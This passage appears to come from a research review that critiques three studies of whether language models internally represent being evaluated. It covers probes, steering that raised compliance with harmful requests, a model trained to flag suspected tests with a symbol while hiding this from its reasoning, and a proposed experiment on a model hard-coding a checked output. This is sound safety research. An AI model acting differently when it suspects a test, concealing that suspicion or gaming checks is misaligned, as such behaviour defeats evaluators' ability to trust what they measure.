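The comparison with random directions is more informative. The best random direction for Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67, and the fitted direction did worse than the best random one in four of the six models. The results show little sign of coupling between the representation and the statements. But the study was unlikely to detect any, because the models rarely mentioned a test and every prompt in this part came from an evaluation.

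Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models along the direction. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B's results were irregular, and it often returned nothing. The pushes were very large, since at a strength of 1 the added vector was as long as the average activation. The steering results include no random pushes of the same length, although I doubt these would make a model talk about evaluations in particular. The bigger problem is that the direction comes from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding a lot of it may just make the model talk about evaluators. The ratings also don't measure whether the model became safer.

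### A probe that survived the rewrites

Nayan and colleagues report what looks like a clear dissociation between a model's internal representation and its answers. They used 400 questions about whether a piece of text comes from testing or from deployment (ordinary use), then added instructions or extra context to the prompts. They trained the probe only on the original prompts.

| Version of the prompt | Gemma-2-9B's accuracy | Probe's AUROC |
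|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Must answer in a fixed format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| Says the assistant is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| Also says how training would change the assistant | 33.8% | 0.991 |

They conclude that the rewrites destroy the answer and leave the representation intact. The third row suggests another interpretation. The sentence about testing appeared before both kinds of question, and the model seems to have treated it as true. Accuracy rose by 27.5 points on the "testing" questions and fell by 57.0 points on the "deployment" ones because the model answered "testing" much more often. The scoring counts that answer as an error on the "deployment" questions, but it is a sensible response to a prompt that says the assistant is being tested.

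The probe's AUROC doesn't show whether the representation changed in the same way, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would be the same if the added sentence had moved every prompt's score towards "testing" by the same amount. The probe's scores might have changed with the added sentence as much as the answers did, or they might still have reflected only the original questions. Comparing the average score before and after the rewrite would distinguish these possibilities. A simpler probe, based on the difference between average activations, stayed near chance on these prompts, so the high AUROC also depends on the type of probe.

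For the causal test, Nayan and colleagues switched to Llama-3.1-8B and steered at three layers at once, because single-layer steering had almost no effect in three other models. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points on 200 prompts, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 2.5 points. Steering towards "evaluation" also made the model worse at distinguishing evaluation transcripts from real ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.552, compared with 0.685 under random steering. Accuracy on maths and general knowledge fell by at most 3 points, so the model still worked fairly normally.

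Nayan and colleagues report that the random controls reproduced none of these effects, but this is true only of pushes towards "evaluation". When they pushed the other way, the AUROC fell to 0.601 with the fitted direction and to 0.608 with the random one. They give one control value for each condition, so we can't tell how much the results vary between random directions.

The effect on safety is also hard to reconcile with the framing experiment. Telling models about a grader made them comply less on average, whereas pushing Llama towards "evaluation" made it comply more. If the grader text affected compliance through this representation, both effects should have the same sign. However, the framing result is an average over 35 models and the other result comes from Llama alone, so we need to compare it with Llama's own response to the grader framing. Perhaps the direction represents "this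 isn't real" more than "someone is judging me". That would fit their finding that calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points.

### A model that marks its own suspicions

Both studies lack a label showing whether the model believed a particular prompt was a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a label using a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known property so that they can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep using the symbol but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning.

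They then varied a clause in the system prompt and, separately, steered the activations. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the symbol.

| Condition | MMLU (exam questions) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | WildChat (real conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause about testing | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| "Evaluation" clause | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| "Deployment" clause | 98.3 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
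| "Not an evaluation" clause | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The "not an evaluation" clause is a useful lexical control because it mentions evaluation but almost eliminates the symbol, which shows that the word alone doesn't trigger it. On the exam questions, this clause lowered the symbol's rate by 99.6 points, while the "deployment" clause lowered it by only 1.4, even though the two seem similar in meaning. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the model can represent itself as deployed and still be taking a test. An experimenter who used only the "deployment" clause as the control could easily have concluded that the symbol had little to do with evaluation.

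The researchers also tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model produced it. The most successful method used a score from the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words. The score compared the lens's probabilities for words about evaluation with those for words about deployment, just before the model began its reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.821 on WildChat, 0.777 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, 0.657 on EvalAwareBench and 0.516 on the Triggers set, with a median of 0.717.

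Even this overstates the lens's success. The score was the best of 22, and the position where it was read, just before the reasoning, was the best of 11. On BBH, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so the lens's success there may be unrelated to evaluation. Without BBH, the lens's median is 0.657. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661 on all four datasets, and a method that trains a second model to answer questions about activations had 0.632.

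The methods may have targeted the wrong concept. The symbol appeared mostly on prompts where the original model's output had included a remark that the question looked like a test item (a rank correlation of 0.42). It was slightly negatively associated with remarks about a user's intention to test the model (−0.09). Without a clause, the symbol appeared in only 5% of responses to harmful requests, the prompts that matter most for safety. The researchers also fitted every method to the original model, whose activations may differ from those of the retrained one.

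The direction that steered best came from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. It predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.485. It therefore changes the answer without tracking the concept, the reverse of several directions described earlier. The prompts within each dataset may differ along another direction, while a strong push along this one may activate a pathway that the model rarely uses on those prompts. Copying in a value that the model produces by itself would help to test this explanation.

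### The missing experiment

The table shows which links each study tested.

| Link | Heidari and colleagues | Nayan and colleagues | Donnelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to representation | Yes, but with loosely matched test prompts | Only whether the probe could still rank the questions | Not directly |
| Text to behaviour | No | Yes, harmful requests | Yes, the § symbol |
| Representation to behaviour, by steering | Statements only | Harmful requests, in one model | The § symbol |
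| Clause masked, or natural value patched | No | No | No |

An experiment on all these links would use one model with open weights, one behaviour and one set of paired prompts. Suppose the model is fixing a program and must choose between repairing the faulty function and hard-coding the one output that an automatic check tests. Half the prompts label the repair A and the shortcut B, and the other half reverse the labels. The output score is y = logit(repair) − logit(shortcut).

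The prompt opens with the critical clause, "This session tests the assistant, not the software", so that every later token can reflect it. Its partner swaps the roles: "This session tests the software, not the assistant." Both clauses contain the word "tests", so that word alone cannot explain a difference in results. Both also describe a test, which helps to separate "someone is judging me" from "this isn't real". Neither specifies what the test measures, because Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that stating this can change behaviour by itself.

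Three control clauses cover the most likely alternatives:

| Control clause | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| "This session uses the desktop, not the laptop." | Any opening sentence of this form makes the model more careful |
| "This session affects the customer, not the software." | Anything that raises the stakes makes it more careful |
| "This session needs the truth, not the gist." | A hint about the desired behaviour is enough |

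If the effect comes from being tested, y should be clearly higher for the critical clause than for its partner and all three controls. The second control matters most because models responded so similarly to "a grader" and "a real situation". If y is just as high when the session affects a customer, the experiment has found an effect of stakes and gives no reason to look for a representation of being tested.

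We would then train a probe for "the assistant is being tested" on templates with different wording. The probe should separate the critical clause from its partner and score the three control clauses close to the partner. We would compare each clause's average score as well as the AUROC.

To mask the clause, we block every later token from attending to it in all layers. We also replace the clause with the sentence about the desktop to check for side effects. If the representation coupling is high but the output coupling is near zero under both masks, something else probably drives the model's choice. If both couplings are high, we go on to patching.

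Suppose y is 1.8 with the critical clause and 0.6 with its partner, a gap of 1.2. We run the partner prompt but set the "being tested" coordinate to its value from the critical prompt, at every token after the clause and in every layer where the probe separates the two prompts. We then run the critical prompt with the coordinate's values from the partner prompt. For comparison, we copy the whole activation at the same places, and we make edits of equal size along random directions, directions from probes trained on shuffled labels, and a direction for high stakes.

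To check that the edit worked, we make the same patch but change the final question to "Is the assistant being tested?" The answer should move towards "yes".

The result that would count against a causal role has four parts:

1. The critical clause raises y compared with its partner and all three controls.
2. Copying the whole activation at the same places transfers most of the gap.
3. Patching the direction makes the model say that it is being tested.
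4. The same patch transfers almost none of the gap in y, and the confidence interval excludes even a fifth of it.

The fourth part needs a sample large enough to rule out an effect of a fifth of the gap, or 0.24 logits. If the patch's true average effect is zero and its standard deviation between templates is 1 logit, an 80% chance that a 95% interval excludes 0.24 requires a standard error of about 0.24 / 2.8 = 0.086. That takes about 136 independent templates.

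This result would show that the model represents being tested and can report it, but that whether it takes the shortcut doesn't depend on that representation. If the reverse patch instead removed most of the gap by forcing the coordinate down to the partner's value, and patching the control directions didn't, that would be good evidence that taking the shortcut does depend on the representation.

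Real safety tests are rarely labelled as tests, so the experiment needs a second stage without the clause. The prompts in each pair could describe the same program and choice, but only one would contain cues that models associate with tests, such as placeholder names and an obvious loophole. We would use the direction from the first stage without retraining it. If it no longer separates the prompts in each pair, or patching it no longer changes the model's choice, the first result applies only when the prompt states outright that the model is being tested.
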